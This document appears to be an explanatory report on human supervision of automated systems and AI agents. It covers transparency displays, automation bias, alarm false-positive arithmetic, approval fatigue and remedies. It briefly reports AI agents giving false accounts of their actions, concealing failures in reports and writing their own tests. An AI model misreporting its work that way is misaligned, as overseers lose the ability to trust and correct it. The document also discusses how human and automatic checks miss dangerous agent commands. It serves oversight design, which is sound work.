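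An employer should weigh the gain in normal running against the harm from a failure multiplied by its probability, and these figures allow a rough comparison. Compared with requiring consent, full automation reduced the time outside the limits by 5.7 seconds after each changed order but increased it by 9.7 seconds after each fault. If every second outside the limits did equal harm, full automation would be better overall once changed orders were more than about 1.7 times as common as faults. In most workplaces, normal events outnumber faults by far more than that, but the seconds rarely do equal harm. A late order loses the warehouse some money, while a robot driving into a picker can do far more harm than a year's late orders. The employer should therefore make the comparison separately for each kind of failure.

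### Keeping the decision with the worker

The first option is to automate the information and leave the decision to a person. The software would report that aisle 6 is blocked, list the orders at risk and show who is working in aisle 7, and the worker would decide where to send the traffic. The evidence on extending automation from interpreting information to choosing actions supports this option, and the worker stays in practice at making the decision. This option suits infrequent, serious decisions that leave her time to think.

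This option cannot work for ordinary trips. If an average trip took three minutes, sixty robots would start twenty trips a minute, and she would have to choose a route every three seconds. She would still depend on the machine's interpretation, so she would need the independent evidence listed in the failure table.

### Requiring consent

Requiring consent takes less of the worker's time, because she only has to accept or reject a decision the software has prepared. In the Idaho experiment, people who approved the software's proposals performed about as well after faults as people working by hand. When an order changed during normal running, they did only slightly better than people without any help, and much worse than the automatic system.

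Consent makes most sense where a wrong action would be hard to undo, such as reopening an aisle after people have been clearing boxes in it. The robots can wait while the worker checks the camera. Consent is least suitable for a long stream of proposals that are almost always right, because someone who has approved hundreds of them may well approve the next one without looking. The Idaho study did not test those conditions, since participants approved proposals for only 20 minutes at a time, with frequent faults to keep them alert. An employer should therefore require consent for only a few kinds of action and keep the number of requests small enough for the worker to check each one.

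### Alternating control

A person and a machine can also take turns. In adaptable automation, the person decides who does what, as in the third Idaho arrangement. In adaptive automation, the machine reassigns tasks automatically, for example by taking over work when the person seems overloaded. Regularly doing part of the task is meant to keep people aware enough to take over the rest.

Experiments give this hope little support. The Idaho participants who could hand sections of the plant back and forth did nearly as well as the automatic system in normal running, but after a fault they were noticeably slower than those who approved each action. An earlier experiment by the same laboratory found no difference between the two arrangements, though its 101 student participants had far less training. *The effect of level of automation and adaptive automation on performance*, an experiment by Kaber,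 varied how much of the time the automation was on, from none to all. Thirty people ran a control task while watching a gauge. The amount of time had little effect on their awareness or their performance on the main task, but it changed how heavy the workload felt and how well they watched the gauge.

Alternating control is therefore mainly a way to adjust workload. The warehouse worker might hand the packing-station traffic to the software during the afternoon rush and take it back when things are quiet. She might also like this arrangement, since the Idaho participants rated it the least complex of the four and the one that left them the most spare attention. But they did not handle faults any better with it, so an employer should not choose an arrangement just because workers prefer it. Each handover also creates a chance that the worker will think the software is controlling a section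 when it isn't.

None of these experiments lasted more than a few days per person, so they cannot show whether working manually once a week would preserve a skill over years. An employer might still want to alternate between manual and automated control in the hope that it does.

### Stopping automatically

The last option is to automate the task fully and have the machine stop by itself when it leaves its safe range, without relying on a person to intervene. If workers are likely to respond late, as the experiments on failures suggest, a plan that needs a worker to act within seconds is a poor one, and an employer should not keep her in that role for reassurance.

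An automatic stop depends on three things. The robot must have a safe state, such as standing still. Something other than the failing part must trigger the stop. If the route software wrongly lists aisle 6 as clear, it will not stop a robot from entering, so each robot needs its own sensor that detects obstacles and triggers the brakes. The stop must also not create a new danger, such as sixty robots blocking the fire exits. An employer can test all of this before the first shift, but a person's attention is much harder to test.

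The worker still has to get the fleet moving again, but she can spend ten minutes on it without anyone getting hurt, which she couldn't do if she had to catch a moving robot.

One warehouse can use several of these arrangements at once, because the employer can choose one for each decision. The robots could make ordinary trips automatically, and each could brake by itself. The software could propose reopening a closed aisle and wait for the worker's consent. The worker could decide herself which orders to delay when not everything will fit on the four o'clock truck, because she may know from a phone call which customer can wait.

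## Showing workers what an opaque machine is doing

The worker at the control desk learns about most of the work from a screen, however the employer divides it. Transparency is how far a machine shows its state, plan, reasons and uncertainty to the person supervising it. Engineers have recommended more transparency since at least the 1970s. But the designer of an opaque system may be unable to show its reasons, because the system cannot report them accurately.

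### What to show when the reasons are missing

Fleet software that picks routes by fixed rules can list the rule and the readings behind each choice, but software that has learned from data usually cannot. An AI agent will write an explanation when asked, but Mitchell and colleagues point to evidence that such explanations may not reflect what drove the action, and that agents have produced reports that conceal failures. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had given a false account of its actions. A supervisor therefore needs some evidence that the machine did not produce and cannot alter.

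A display can give her much of what she needs without explanations, by showing the machine's current mode, the goal it is working towards and its next action. The fleet software has to store these as settings and commands to run, so the display can read them directly. They are good evidence of what the robots are about to do, but not of whether the robots should do it. An agent's written plan is weaker evidence, because the agent can depart from it. Mitchell and colleagues note that the developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed still treated the plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent would do. It is safer to display the command waiting to run.

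A confidence figure is informative only if somebody has compared it with results. If the software gives a thousand aisles a 90 percent chance of being clear, about 900 of them should be clear. Information about the system's known limits has to come from people, such as the manufacturer's testers or the pickers who noticed that shiny film causes scanner errors. The display can then show a warning whenever a route passes pallets wrapped in that film.

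The display also needs to show the independent evidence listed in the failure table, such as video from cameras wired straight to the desk or reports from pickers who press a button when an aisle is blocked.

### One screen for one aisle

In 2014 Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory proposed a model of what a machine should show. Its three levels correspond to Endsley's three levels of situation awareness. The machine shows its goal and current actions at the first level, the reasons for them at the second, and its predictions and their uncertainty at the third.

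Suppose the fleet software is about to send nine robots through aisle 6. A screen that follows the model, with one row added at the end, could look like this:

| Worker's question | What the screen shows | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| What is it doing? | Day mode; nine robots heading for aisle 6 with orders for the four o'clock truck | Settings and commands in the fleet software |
| Why? | Robot 31 scanned aisle 6 at 14:10 and found it clear; aisle 7 is closed for picking | The software's record of the readings it used |
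| What does it expect next? | First robot enters in 40 seconds; last order reaches packing at 15:35 | The software's forecast |
| How sure is it? | The scan is 25 minutes old; film-wrapped pallets in this aisle | The same record, and the site's list of known limits |
| Does other evidence agree? | Camera picture of aisle 6, taken at 14:35 | A camera wired to the desk |

The last row is necessary because the model covers only what the machine discloses. If the boxes fell at 14:20, the software can fill in the first four rows consistently and still send nine robots into the boxes. Putting the camera picture beside the software's version saves the worker from looking for it. Without the times, a worker who sees boxes on the camera might assume that the picture is old, rather than the scan.

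She could not read such a screen for every aisle all day, so it should open only when she selects an aisle or when two sources disagree.

### Mode confusion

Mode confusion occurs when a worker believes the machine is in one mode but it is in another. An instruction that would have been right in the first mode then has an effect she did not intend.

On 20 January 1992, an Air Inter Airbus A320 approaching Strasbourg flew into a mountainside, killing 87 of the 96 people on board. The autopilot could make the aircraft descend at either a chosen angle or a chosen vertical speed. The pilots set both with the same knob and read both in the same small window. An angle of 3.3 degrees appeared as "-3.3", and a speed of 3,300 feet per minute appeared as "-33". The crew probably entered an angle while the autopilot was in vertical-speed mode, which made the aircraft descend about four times as fast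 as they intended, but French investigators could not establish this for certain.

Airbus later changed the window to show vertical speed in full, as "-3300", which a pilot is unlikely to mistake for an angle. The old design already had a label naming the mode, but Airbus changed the number itself, which pilots had to look at anyway to set it.

The same reasoning applies to a fleet left in night mode, which allows robots to use the walkways. The word "night" in a corner of the screen is easy to miss. If the map colours every walkway that is open to robots, the worker can see where they may go without looking away from the map. It would be better still not to rely on workers noticing the mode, and the software could prevent the fleet from running in night mode while pickers are signed in on the floor.

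### What the reviews find

Most experiments on transparency give people the same automated help, vary how much information they get about it, and compare the results. Van de Merwe's *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control* reviewed 17 of these experiments and found an overall trend towards better awareness and performance with more transparency. When people supervised a machine or responded to its proposals, these improvements came without extra workload, although results varied with the task and the design of the display.

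In a later experiment, Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues had 34 professional ships' navigators interpret information from an automatic system for avoiding collisions and groundings (*The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*). The system's transparency affected the navigators' awareness and performance, but not their workload.

The largest review, *Meta-analysis Qualifying and Quantifying the Benefits of Automation Transparency* (Sargent, Walters and Wickens, 2023), covered 81 studies. *Weather Forecasting Automation Error Type, Reliability, and Transparency Affect Use* (Short, 2026) reports the review's effect sizes separately for routine work and for recovery after the automation failed. An effect size of 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.8 large.

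| Effect of more transparency on | Routine work | Recovery from a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the automation | +0.72 | +1.12 |
| Dependence on the automation | +0.22 | +0.92 |
| Error rate | −1.02 | −0.44 |

People made fewer errors with transparent automation both when it worked and when it failed, which is good evidence for transparency. But during failures, when a supervising worker is most needed, the benefit was less than half as large, and dependence on the automation rose about four times as much. This does not prove that people followed wrong advice, since their errors still fell. It does suggest that employers should not judge how well a display will support workers during a failure by how well it supports them on an ordinary day.

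Rajabiyazdi (2023) is more sceptical in *How Machine Learning Transparency Affects Decision Making*. Of the 46 experiments Rajabiyazdi found that met a stricter standard, few were comparable, because researchers had used "transparency" to mean such different things. Ten compared showing one kind of information about the automation with not showing it. In *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency*, Rajabiyazdi could not conclude from these ten that transparency improves performance on average.

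Ten experiments could easily miss a moderate benefit, and Rajabiyazdi had not yet analysed the results for awareness, workload or trust, so this does not overturn the findings of Sargent and colleagues. But the objection to pooling is still strong, because an employer cannot use an average over graphs, written reasons, confidence ratings and raw data to decide which of them to buy. Rajabiyazdi also ran an experiment in which 24 chemical engineering students judged the condition of hydraulic parts with the help of a machine-learning program. Showing them which readings had most influenced the program's output, or its decision rules, or both, made no detectable difference to their performance, trust or workload.

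The benefit of transparency may also depend on how attentive the worker is. *The benefits of automation transparency* (2025) found that more transparency made people's use of automation more accurate only if they scored higher on a measure of attention. An employer who tests a new screen only on the most attentive workers may therefore overestimate how much it will help the rest of the shift.

### The US Army's experiment

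*Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2026), a US Army study, appears to show that transparency does harm. It tested 24 army aviators, who averaged about 2,600 flight hours each. In a simple simulator, they had to keep a moving circle on a target, answer radio calls, manage fuel and respond to warning lights, all at the same time. An automatic helper could take over any of these tasks, with roughly 80 percent accuracy. It was designed to relieve the aviator when the workload estimated by a computer model was too high, and to hand tasks back when it was too low.

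Each pilot completed four ten-minute sessions. In two of them, an extra panel showed the estimated workload and the limits at which the helper would act. In the other two, pilots had only the switches for the helper. The researchers also compared forced handoffs, in which the helper took and returned tasks by itself, with voluntary ones, in which it coloured a switch as a suggestion and the pilot decided. From time to time, the simulation froze and the pilots answered questions about the situation.

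Vogl and colleagues conclude that the panel raised workload and reduced awareness. They recommend leaving such information off by default and letting pilots decide on handoffs. Their own averages support the advice about handoffs much better than the advice about the panel. These are the awareness scores, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Session | Perceiving | Understanding | Anticipating |
|---|---|---|---|
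| No panel, forced handoffs | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.21 |
| No panel, voluntary handoffs | 0.51 | 0.85 | 0.36 |
| Panel, forced handoffs | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| Panel, voluntary handoffs | 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.54 |

Pilots' understanding was somewhat lower with the panel, but their anticipation was higher, averaging 0.63 with it and 0.29 without it. These averages conflict with the study's text, according to which pilots anticipated better without the panel.

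The workload result has the same problem. It rests mainly on two measures, how efficiently the pilots combined their tasks and how well they responded to the warning lights. According to the text, the panel made both worse, but the averages in the table show that both were better with it. The pilots rated their own workload almost the same, at 61.0 out of 100 with the panel and 61.4 without it. Either the table or the text must be wrong, and until the laboratory corrects the error, the study is not a good reason to take information away from a supervisor.

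The finding on handoffs is more consistent. Pilots who decided on handoffs themselves understood the situation better, with or without the panel. Part of this advantage may come from the questions. One was about which tasks had been automated in the previous round, which a pilot who had just pressed the switch would naturally remember. But these pilots scored lower on perceiving the current state.

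They also looked less at the fuel task while it was automated, spending about 13 percent of their viewing time on it, compared with 26 percent when the handoffs were forced. Vogl and colleagues interpret this as well-judged trust, but it could equally be complacency, since the automation got about a fifth of its work wrong.

### Explanations that make wrong answers convincing

An explanation may help a supervisor accept a machine's correct decisions without helping her reject its wrong ones. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) reports an experiment in which 131 students chose which of two uncrewed vehicles to send on each of 200 missions. A program recommended a vehicle for each mission and was wrong a quarter of the time. For half the missions, the students also saw graphs showing how the program had scored each vehicle and which conditions, such as rain, it had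 taken into account.

With the graphs, the students accepted correct advice more often, decided faster and found the work less demanding. They also became more inclined to agree with the program in general, and were no better at rejecting wrong advice, even though the graphs made the program's errors visible. If the program had not accounted for rain on a vehicle's route, the rain symbol was missing from the graph, but a student had to compare the graph with the map to notice.

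The aisle 6 screen could mislead in the same way. "Robot 31 found the aisle clear" is a good reason, but it doesn't mention the boxes. A display is more likely to help if it checks the route calculation against obstacles that pickers or cameras have reported and highlights any that the calculation left out.

Written explanations also carry the risk that people will judge them by their style. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which people took fluent wording, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign that an answer was accurate. They also warn that an explanation can fix the machine's answer in people's minds before they have formed their own view. One remedy they list is to have people record a decision before seeing the machine's. In the warehouse, this would be practical for reopening an aisle, which happens a few times a day, but not for ordinary routes.

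Showing raw readings instead of a finished explanation might avoid some of this. Short tested the idea in two experiments, with 208 and 163 people, who used an automatic snow forecast to decide whether to close a school. Some of them also saw the data behind the forecast. In the second experiment the forecasting program miscalculated, so the data could in principle have exposed the mistake. Short found only a trend in which the data seemed to help most when the forecasts were less reliable.

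Confidence ratings did not help the students with the vehicles either. About half of them saw whether the program was "highly" or "somewhat" confident. It was right 90 percent of the time when highly confident and 60 percent of the time when somewhat confident. On average, seeing the rating made no difference to the students' accuracy. When confidence was lower, they rejected more of both the wrong and the right advice.

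Advice that is right 60 percent of the time is still worth following if a person has no other information, so a low confidence rating helps only when it leads the person to check the advice properly. In an earlier study of icing warnings, by McGuirl and Sarter (2006), low-confidence advice was right only 25 percent of the time, so simply disagreeing with it was usually correct. Pilots who saw the ratings were less prone to follow wrong advice. Before displaying confidence ratings, an employer should ask the supplier how often low-confidence advice is wrong.

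### More than anyone can read

AI agents record their reasoning text, their plans, the messages they exchange and each tool call (each use of another program). A designer could display all of this instead of choosing what to show, but *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that an operator who sees every tool call may miss the one that matters among hundreds. If an agent made 400 calls in a morning, checking them at fifteen seconds each would take an hour and forty minutes. However, an operator who sees only the overall plan cannot catch a wrong detail in a single command.

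People find it slow and unpleasant to check everything a system does. In the workshops behind *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 test answers, about fifteen seconds each. Many began by checking every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They had better experiences when they worked out where the system was strong or weak, or focused on borderline cases. To work this way, an overseer needs to know the system's typical errors, which a complete log does not provide.

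A display for an agent should therefore choose which actions to show based on their consequences. It could put actions that are hard to undo, such as deleting files or sending money, at the top. Mitchell and colleagues suggest leaving checks that need no judgement to software and showing the rest in batches, so that the person reviews a finished piece of work with all its changes side by side. Asking the person to approve every step would cause its own fatigue.

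The full log is still useful as a record. Mitchell and colleagues propose checking the agent's summaries against the raw log of its actions to find where they differ. This works only if the log is independent of the agent, so the system that carries out the commands should write it, and the agent should have no permission to edit it.

### How radiologists dealt with opaque tools

Professionals already work with tools whose results come without an explanation, and they respond in different ways. For *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (2022), Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina observed radiologists in three departments of a large US hospital who used AI tools to help diagnose breast cancer, diagnose lung cancer and estimate children's bone age. In all three, the tools' results often differed from the radiologists' first judgements with no explanation, which left the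 radiologists less certain.

Radiologists in only one of the three departments consistently used the tool's results. They put effort into what the study calls interrogation, relating the tool's result to their own knowledge until they could decide what to make of the difference. Radiologists in the other two departments did not do this, and did not use the tools' results in their final decisions.

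The study followed how radiologists worked in a single hospital, so it cannot show which department made more accurate diagnoses. Ignoring a poor tool may have been sensible. The study does show that skilled people can benefit from an opaque tool without an explanation if they can examine the case themselves. A radiologist always has the scan to compare with the tool's result. The warehouse worker can make a similar check only in aisles that have a camera, and only when her other duties leave her time to look.

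## Keeping attention on machines that rarely fail

A camera picture of aisle 6 helps only if the worker looks at it. On most days the aisle is clear, the software is right, and looking makes no difference. Three things can make her miss the rare case when the software is wrong. Her attention may fade over a long watch, even if she has nothing else to do. She may become complacent, staying alert but turning to other work because the fleet seems to be running well. Or she may show automation bias, following the software's advice when it is wrong or missing a problem because the software did not flag it. A break may restore faded attention, but it does little for a worker who is busy answering the packing stations when the robots go wrong.

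### Attention that fades during a watch

In the 1940s, Norman Mackworth tried to work out how long radar operators on aircraft should keep watch in one shift. Shalev describes the test he designed in *Mackworth’s clock is still ticking*. People watched a pointer move around a blank circle, one equal step each second. The pointer skipped a step twelve times in 20 minutes, and they had to report each skip. Some people watched for an hour, some for two hours, and some for two half-hours with a half-hour break between them.

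People's accuracy at spotting skips fell by about 10 percent in the first half hour, then declined more slowly as they kept watching. Those who took the break performed as well afterward as they had at the start.

Mackworth also tried giving people a reason to pay attention. One group had to listen for a telephone while they watched, which made their results worse overall. After an hour, the telephone rang once with a message telling them to try harder, and their performance rose sharply. Another group learned that an aircraft on a second display was entering a danger zone, where they should expect more signals, but this made no difference. The improvement after the call suggests that the watchers had not simply used up their ability to concentrate, although we can't tell from one call whether repeated calls would keep working.

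Shalev notes that researchers can now produce a decline in attention within minutes, rather than half an hour, by making the task harder. The clock test also differs from most supervising jobs because its watchers had a skip to report every couple of minutes and usually nothing else to do. The warehouse desk is most like the test on a quiet night shift. During the afternoon rush, the worker has plenty to keep her awake, but none of it concerns aisle 6, so she may miss a problem there.

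### Complacency

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, studied forty people who had too much to do as they flew a simple flight simulation on a personal computer in four 30-minute sessions. The participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic routine watched for malfunctions in the aircraft's systems. The routine missed some malfunctions, which the participants were supposed to catch.

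For some people, the routine detected a constant share of malfunctions, either low or high. For others, the share switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine were substantially worse at catching the malfunctions it missed. When people had only the systems to watch, they caught these malfunctions very efficiently, whether or not the routine's reliability varied.

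Competition between tasks explains this better than fading attention does, since people with only one thing to watch should have been the most bored. A person with three jobs has to take attention from one of them, and the job that a machine already seems to be handling is an obvious and sometimes sensible choice. The experiment counted the failures people missed, not how often they looked, so it does not show that they looked too rarely.

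Reducing the worker's competing tasks is a more practical way to keep her alert than making the fleet software perform worse every ten minutes. As long as she also responds to the packing stations, her job has the same structure as the one in which people missed the most failures.

### Automation bias

Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the research on complacency and automation bias in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). They found complacency among both experts and novices when people had several tasks at once, and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it. Automation bias also affected experts and novices, in teams as well as individually, and training and instructions did not prevent it. They concluded that the two problems overlap and that attention plays a central part in both.

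The phrase "did not prevent" allows for some effect, and the review predates today's AI agents. But the finding is still a good reason not to count a poster telling workers to stay alert as a safeguard. The result about teams also matters because employers often respond to a missed error by adding a second reviewer. If both people see the software's answer first, the second may accept it for the same reason as the first.

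Advice that is easy to follow can make the bias stronger. In *Fast, Accurate, but Sometimes Too-Compelling Support*, Warden, Wickens and colleagues (2023) had 56 people search a room of 48 objects for one they had just been shown. They searched unaided or with help from a headset that showed an arrow pointing to the object, a small map marking it, or a picture of it. For half the people, the help indicated the wrong object on 17 percent of searches.

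In an earlier experiment, where the help was always right, the arrow saved 5 seconds per search, the map 4 and the picture 1. The arrow and the map again worked better than the picture this time. However, the cue that helped most when it was right was also the one people most often followed when it was wrong, without examining the object it indicated. An employer who compares two warehouse displays only on how quickly workers respond could therefore choose the one that misleads them more.

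*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the largest recent test of how people respond to a wrong proposal from an AI system. Anthropic, which makes the programming agent Claude Code and has an interest in the result, studied 1,053 paid professional testers as they used it. The agent regularly asked for permission to run commands. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. No dangerous command could run.

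The testers caught 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6 percent. An automatic checker that Anthropic was about to switch on for most customers blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. It let through only six that the testers had caught.

The testers were not working on their own code, so they had little to lose, and they might have been more careful at their own jobs. They knew somebody was evaluating them, but not on what. The study also did not compare the AI's commands with ones proposed by a human colleague, so it cannot separate trust in the AI from the habit of clicking "approve". But even if people caught four times as many such commands on their own systems, they would still miss almost half.

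Some of the developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed trusted agents most in the areas they knew least about. One had released a feature in a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reading every line and finding that the lines "looked legit". Another gave the same request to two agents and felt more confident when they agreed. This check is reasonable if the agents make different mistakes, but two agents trained on similar material may well make the same one.

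### What an alarm can and cannot do

Many employers would respond by adding an alarm, so that the worker need not watch at all until something goes wrong. Suppose that 1 of the fleet software's actions in 1,000 is faulty. The alarm catches 95 percent of faulty actions but also sounds on 5 percent of good ones. For 100,000 actions, the numbers are:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
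| Faulty actions | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Good actions | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |
| Total | 5,090 | 94,910 | 100,000 |

Of the 5,090 alarms, 95 are real, or about 1 in 54. Most are false because good actions far outnumber faulty ones, so even 5 percent of the good actions is a large number.

At twenty trips a minute, the fleet makes 9,600 trips in an eight-hour shift. The worker would hear about 490 alarms, roughly one a minute, and about nine of them would be real. If she dismissed every alarm without looking, she would be right 53 times out of 54, and on an ordinary day she would see no reason to change. So workers learn to answer all alarms, including the real ones, late or with only a brief look, or they turn the sound off. Warden and colleagues report that false alarms affect how far people rely on a machine more than misses do.

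Workers can also rely too much on an alarm's silence. When this alarm stays quiet, the action is faulty only about once in 19,000 times, so a worker who trusts the silence will almost always be right. But if she stops looking at the cameras as a result, nobody will catch the faults the alarm misses.

Making the alarm more sensitive barely helps. If it caught every fault, 1 alarm in 51 would be real. Cutting the false alarms from 5 percent of good actions to 0.5 percent would make it about 1 in 6. But the two kinds of error usually trade off against each other, as the figures in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* illustrate. An early version of the company's checker used a fast filter, followed by a slower check of whatever the filter had stopped:

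| | Harmless actions stopped | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Filter and slower check | 0.4% | 17% |

If 1 action in 1,000 were dangerous, about 1 stop in 92 would be justified with the filter alone, and about 1 in 6 with both steps. But using both steps lets through more than twice as many dangerous actions as the filter alone. The miss rates are rough because they come from only 52 dangerous actions.

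An employer can avoid part of the trade-off by using the alarm only where faults are more common. Suppose that 1 in 50 trips involving film-wrapped pallets goes wrong. If the same alarm were limited to those trips, more than a quarter of its alerts would be correct, which gives a worker good reason to look up.

### Approval fatigue

Supervisors of AI agents face a similar problem when the agent asks for permission. Mitchell and colleagues describe approval fatigue, in which people who repeatedly approve such requests stop paying close attention to what they are approving.

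Anthropic reported earlier in 2026 that users accepted 93 percent of Claude Code's permission requests, and in August it put the figure at 97 percent. These rates alone are weak evidence of fatigue, because a perfectly attentive person would also approve nearly all the requests if nearly all were harmless. Better evidence comes from testers, who blocked about 17 percent of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session but only about 5 percent of those that appeared after 50 or more requests. Fatigue may not explain the whole drop, because people who click without reading also get through more requests.

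Anthropic found that 62 percent of users had either turned off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for command-line commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

A survey of 203 developers suggests that those who carefully review an agent's code are only slightly more careful when approving its actions. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked about seven types of action, such as running destructive commands or reading files that contain passwords. Sixty-four percent of the developers often approved at least one type without close review. The figure was 61 percent among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, and 67 percent among the rest. Reviewing the code does not make up for this, because an agent can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the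 code it delivers.

Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70 percent said they often approved something without close review, compared with 43 percent of the others. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. This adjustment matters because heavier users might both hear of more problems and approve more requests. Developers of systems whose failure could injure people also reported less careful approval than other developers, for six of the seven types of action. The survey relied on self-reports from a sample that was not meant to represent all developers, so comparisons within it are more useful than the exact percentages.

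Lack of time is part of the explanation. In the same survey, 69 percent agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code agents produce. The developers in Dhanorkar and colleagues' interviews saved time by reviewing test results instead of code, or by skimming the agent's summary for anything odd. One said that critiquing every step was "not scalable if I have to move fast". Every time an agent corrected a mistake, they had to review the code again because the agent might have changed something else.

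Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness. That seems right, but it does not make the shortcuts safe. Passing tests do not rule out errors that the tests don't cover, and in some cases the agent had also written the tests.

Mitchell and colleagues also warn of a feedback loop. Developers often use people's approval to train or evaluate AI systems. If tired people approve whatever reads smoothly, training may favour agents that write confident, easily skimmed summaries, which would make the next reviewer's job harder. Mitchell and colleagues do not show that this has happened.

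### An inventory of remedies

Mitchell and colleagues collected possible remedies from research on automation and human-computer interaction, added a few of their own, and sorted them into six groups:

| Group | Examples |
|---|---|
| Deliberate friction | The person records a decision before seeing the machine's, chooses whether to see the machine's answer at all, or states what evidence would change her mind |
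| Decision design | The agent acts alone within set limits; the person reviews finished work in batches; software checks whatever needs no judgement |
| Monitoring the reviewer | The employer tracks whether reviews get shorter or disagreements rarer, or plants errors to see whether the reviewer finds them |
| Training | People practise without the machine and learn to notice their own fatigue |
| Scheduling | Breaks, rotation, and sharing a long task among several people |
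| Role design | Reviewers know the subject, gain nothing from approving, and have no output targets that punish careful checking |

They recommend combining several remedies. Breaks, rotation and planted errors still work when a person's judgement is already failing, whereas a question on the screen depends on her taking it seriously. Few of the candidate remedies in the inventory have direct evidence from people who supervise AI agents.

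### Recording a judgement first

People who record their own decision before seeing the machine's are less likely to be swayed by it, and this also leaves a record of what each decided. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which requiring steps like this reduced over-reliance, though in settings simpler than supervising agents.

The remedy has two limits. The worker must be able to judge the case without the machine, so she needs a camera picture or a colleague in the aisle. The remedy also works only when the machine gives her advice. If the software never flags aisle 6, she has no occasion to record her own judgment, so the remedy doesn't help with problems the machine does not flag.

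Writing judgements also takes time. At, say, 30 seconds each, ten a shift take her five minutes, but one for each of 490 alarms would take more than four hours, and she would probably end up writing the same words each time.

### Fewer and weightier approvals

Indirect evidence supports limiting approvals to a few serious actions. Claude Code's users reject 3 percent of individual permission requests but 39 percent of the plans it presents for approval. A plan gives people more to disagree with than a single command does, so the difference does not reflect attention alone. But it does show that people who approve nearly every small request are still willing to reject a plan.

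Experienced users also ask for this. *Hedwig* (2026) surveyed 21 of them. Eleven preferred an agent to check in at key milestones, and another two wanted to hear from it only when something risky or unexpected happened. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65 percent wanted a check-in before changes to critical or security-sensitive code, and 57 percent when the instructions were ambiguous.

Anthropic uses an automatic checker to review an agent's small actions. It calls in the user after blocking three actions in a row or twenty in a session. The checker receives the user's request and the agent's proposed action, but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations cannot influence its decision. Similarly, a robot's obstacle sensor triggers the brakes regardless of what the route software reports.

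Anthropic compared sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3 percent of those with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those with the checker. People who chose the checker may have been doing different work, so the checker may not account for the whole difference. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. An employer who adopts such a checker should therefore have workers focus the attention it saves on those few changes, since they may otherwise become complacent about the checker as well.

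### Reviewing in batches

Reviewing an agent's changes in a batch lets a person see how they fit together, which is hard when the changes arrive one at a time between other tasks. Wu and colleagues found that developers who compared the old and new versions of the code were less likely to let through four of the riskiest types of action. Careful people may be more likely both to compare versions and to catch risky actions, but having something concrete to inspect could also help.

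The batch has to be small. More than half of the developers in the same survey found it difficult to review large changes or changes spread over many files. Reviewing in batches is also useful only for actions the person can still undo. The warehouse worker can review an afternoon's delivery schedule before the software puts it into effect, but reviewing an afternoon's robot movements afterward cannot protect anyone who was standing in aisle 7.

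### Breaks and rotation

Breaks have the clearest experimental support of any remedy for fading attention, because people watching a clock in Mackworth's experiments recovered completely after half an hour away from it. Breaks are less likely to cure complacency, which arises from competing work rather than from time spent watching alone.

Rotation between people has a drawback that could not show up in the clock test, where a person can start watching the pointer at once. A supervisor, like Bainbridge's plant operators, first needs time to get a feel for the process. If that takes 15 minutes and she hands over after 30, she spends half her watch catching up. Two people in the same room could avoid most of this by swapping duties, so that one follows the robots while the other answers the packing stations. Each would have fewer competing tasks and would still know roughly what was happening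 when they swapped.

A phone call from a colleague might help a worker alone on a night shift stay attentive, as the message did in Mackworth's experiment. A question about the work, such as which aisles are slow tonight, would at least make the worker look.

### Monitoring the supervisor

An employer can also look for signs that the worker has stopped checking. Her reviews may become shorter while her approval rate stays the same, or she may stop asking for more information even when the stakes rise. These signs are ambiguous, because a worker also gets faster as she learns the job and finds less to object to when the machine improves.

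Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance and that an employer could reuse the data to judge performance. A measure also loses its value once people know they are judged by it. If the employer rewards long reviews, a worker can leave the window open while doing something else. It is safer to use the figures to decide when the desk needs a second person or a shorter watch.

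### Whether people will accept the friction, or adapt without it

People tend to dislike being slowed down. Mitchell and colleagues concede that early evidence points to a conflict between what users like and what reduces over-reliance. Users who find the checks annoying can turn them off. According to Anthropic, the software company Gusto adopted the automatic checker because permission fatigue was pushing its engineers towards bypassing the checks entirely. Checks don't protect anyone if people bypass them, so an employer has to use them sparingly and put them where workers can see why they are needed.

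Another objection is that the problem will pass, because people may learn how far to trust agents as they did with search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the person has to authorise while the work is under way. They also argue that agents are changing faster than people can adapt, and they point to users who report losing concentration and to a study of brain activity in people writing essays with AI. The essay study is weak support, since writing an essay is very different from supervising a machine.

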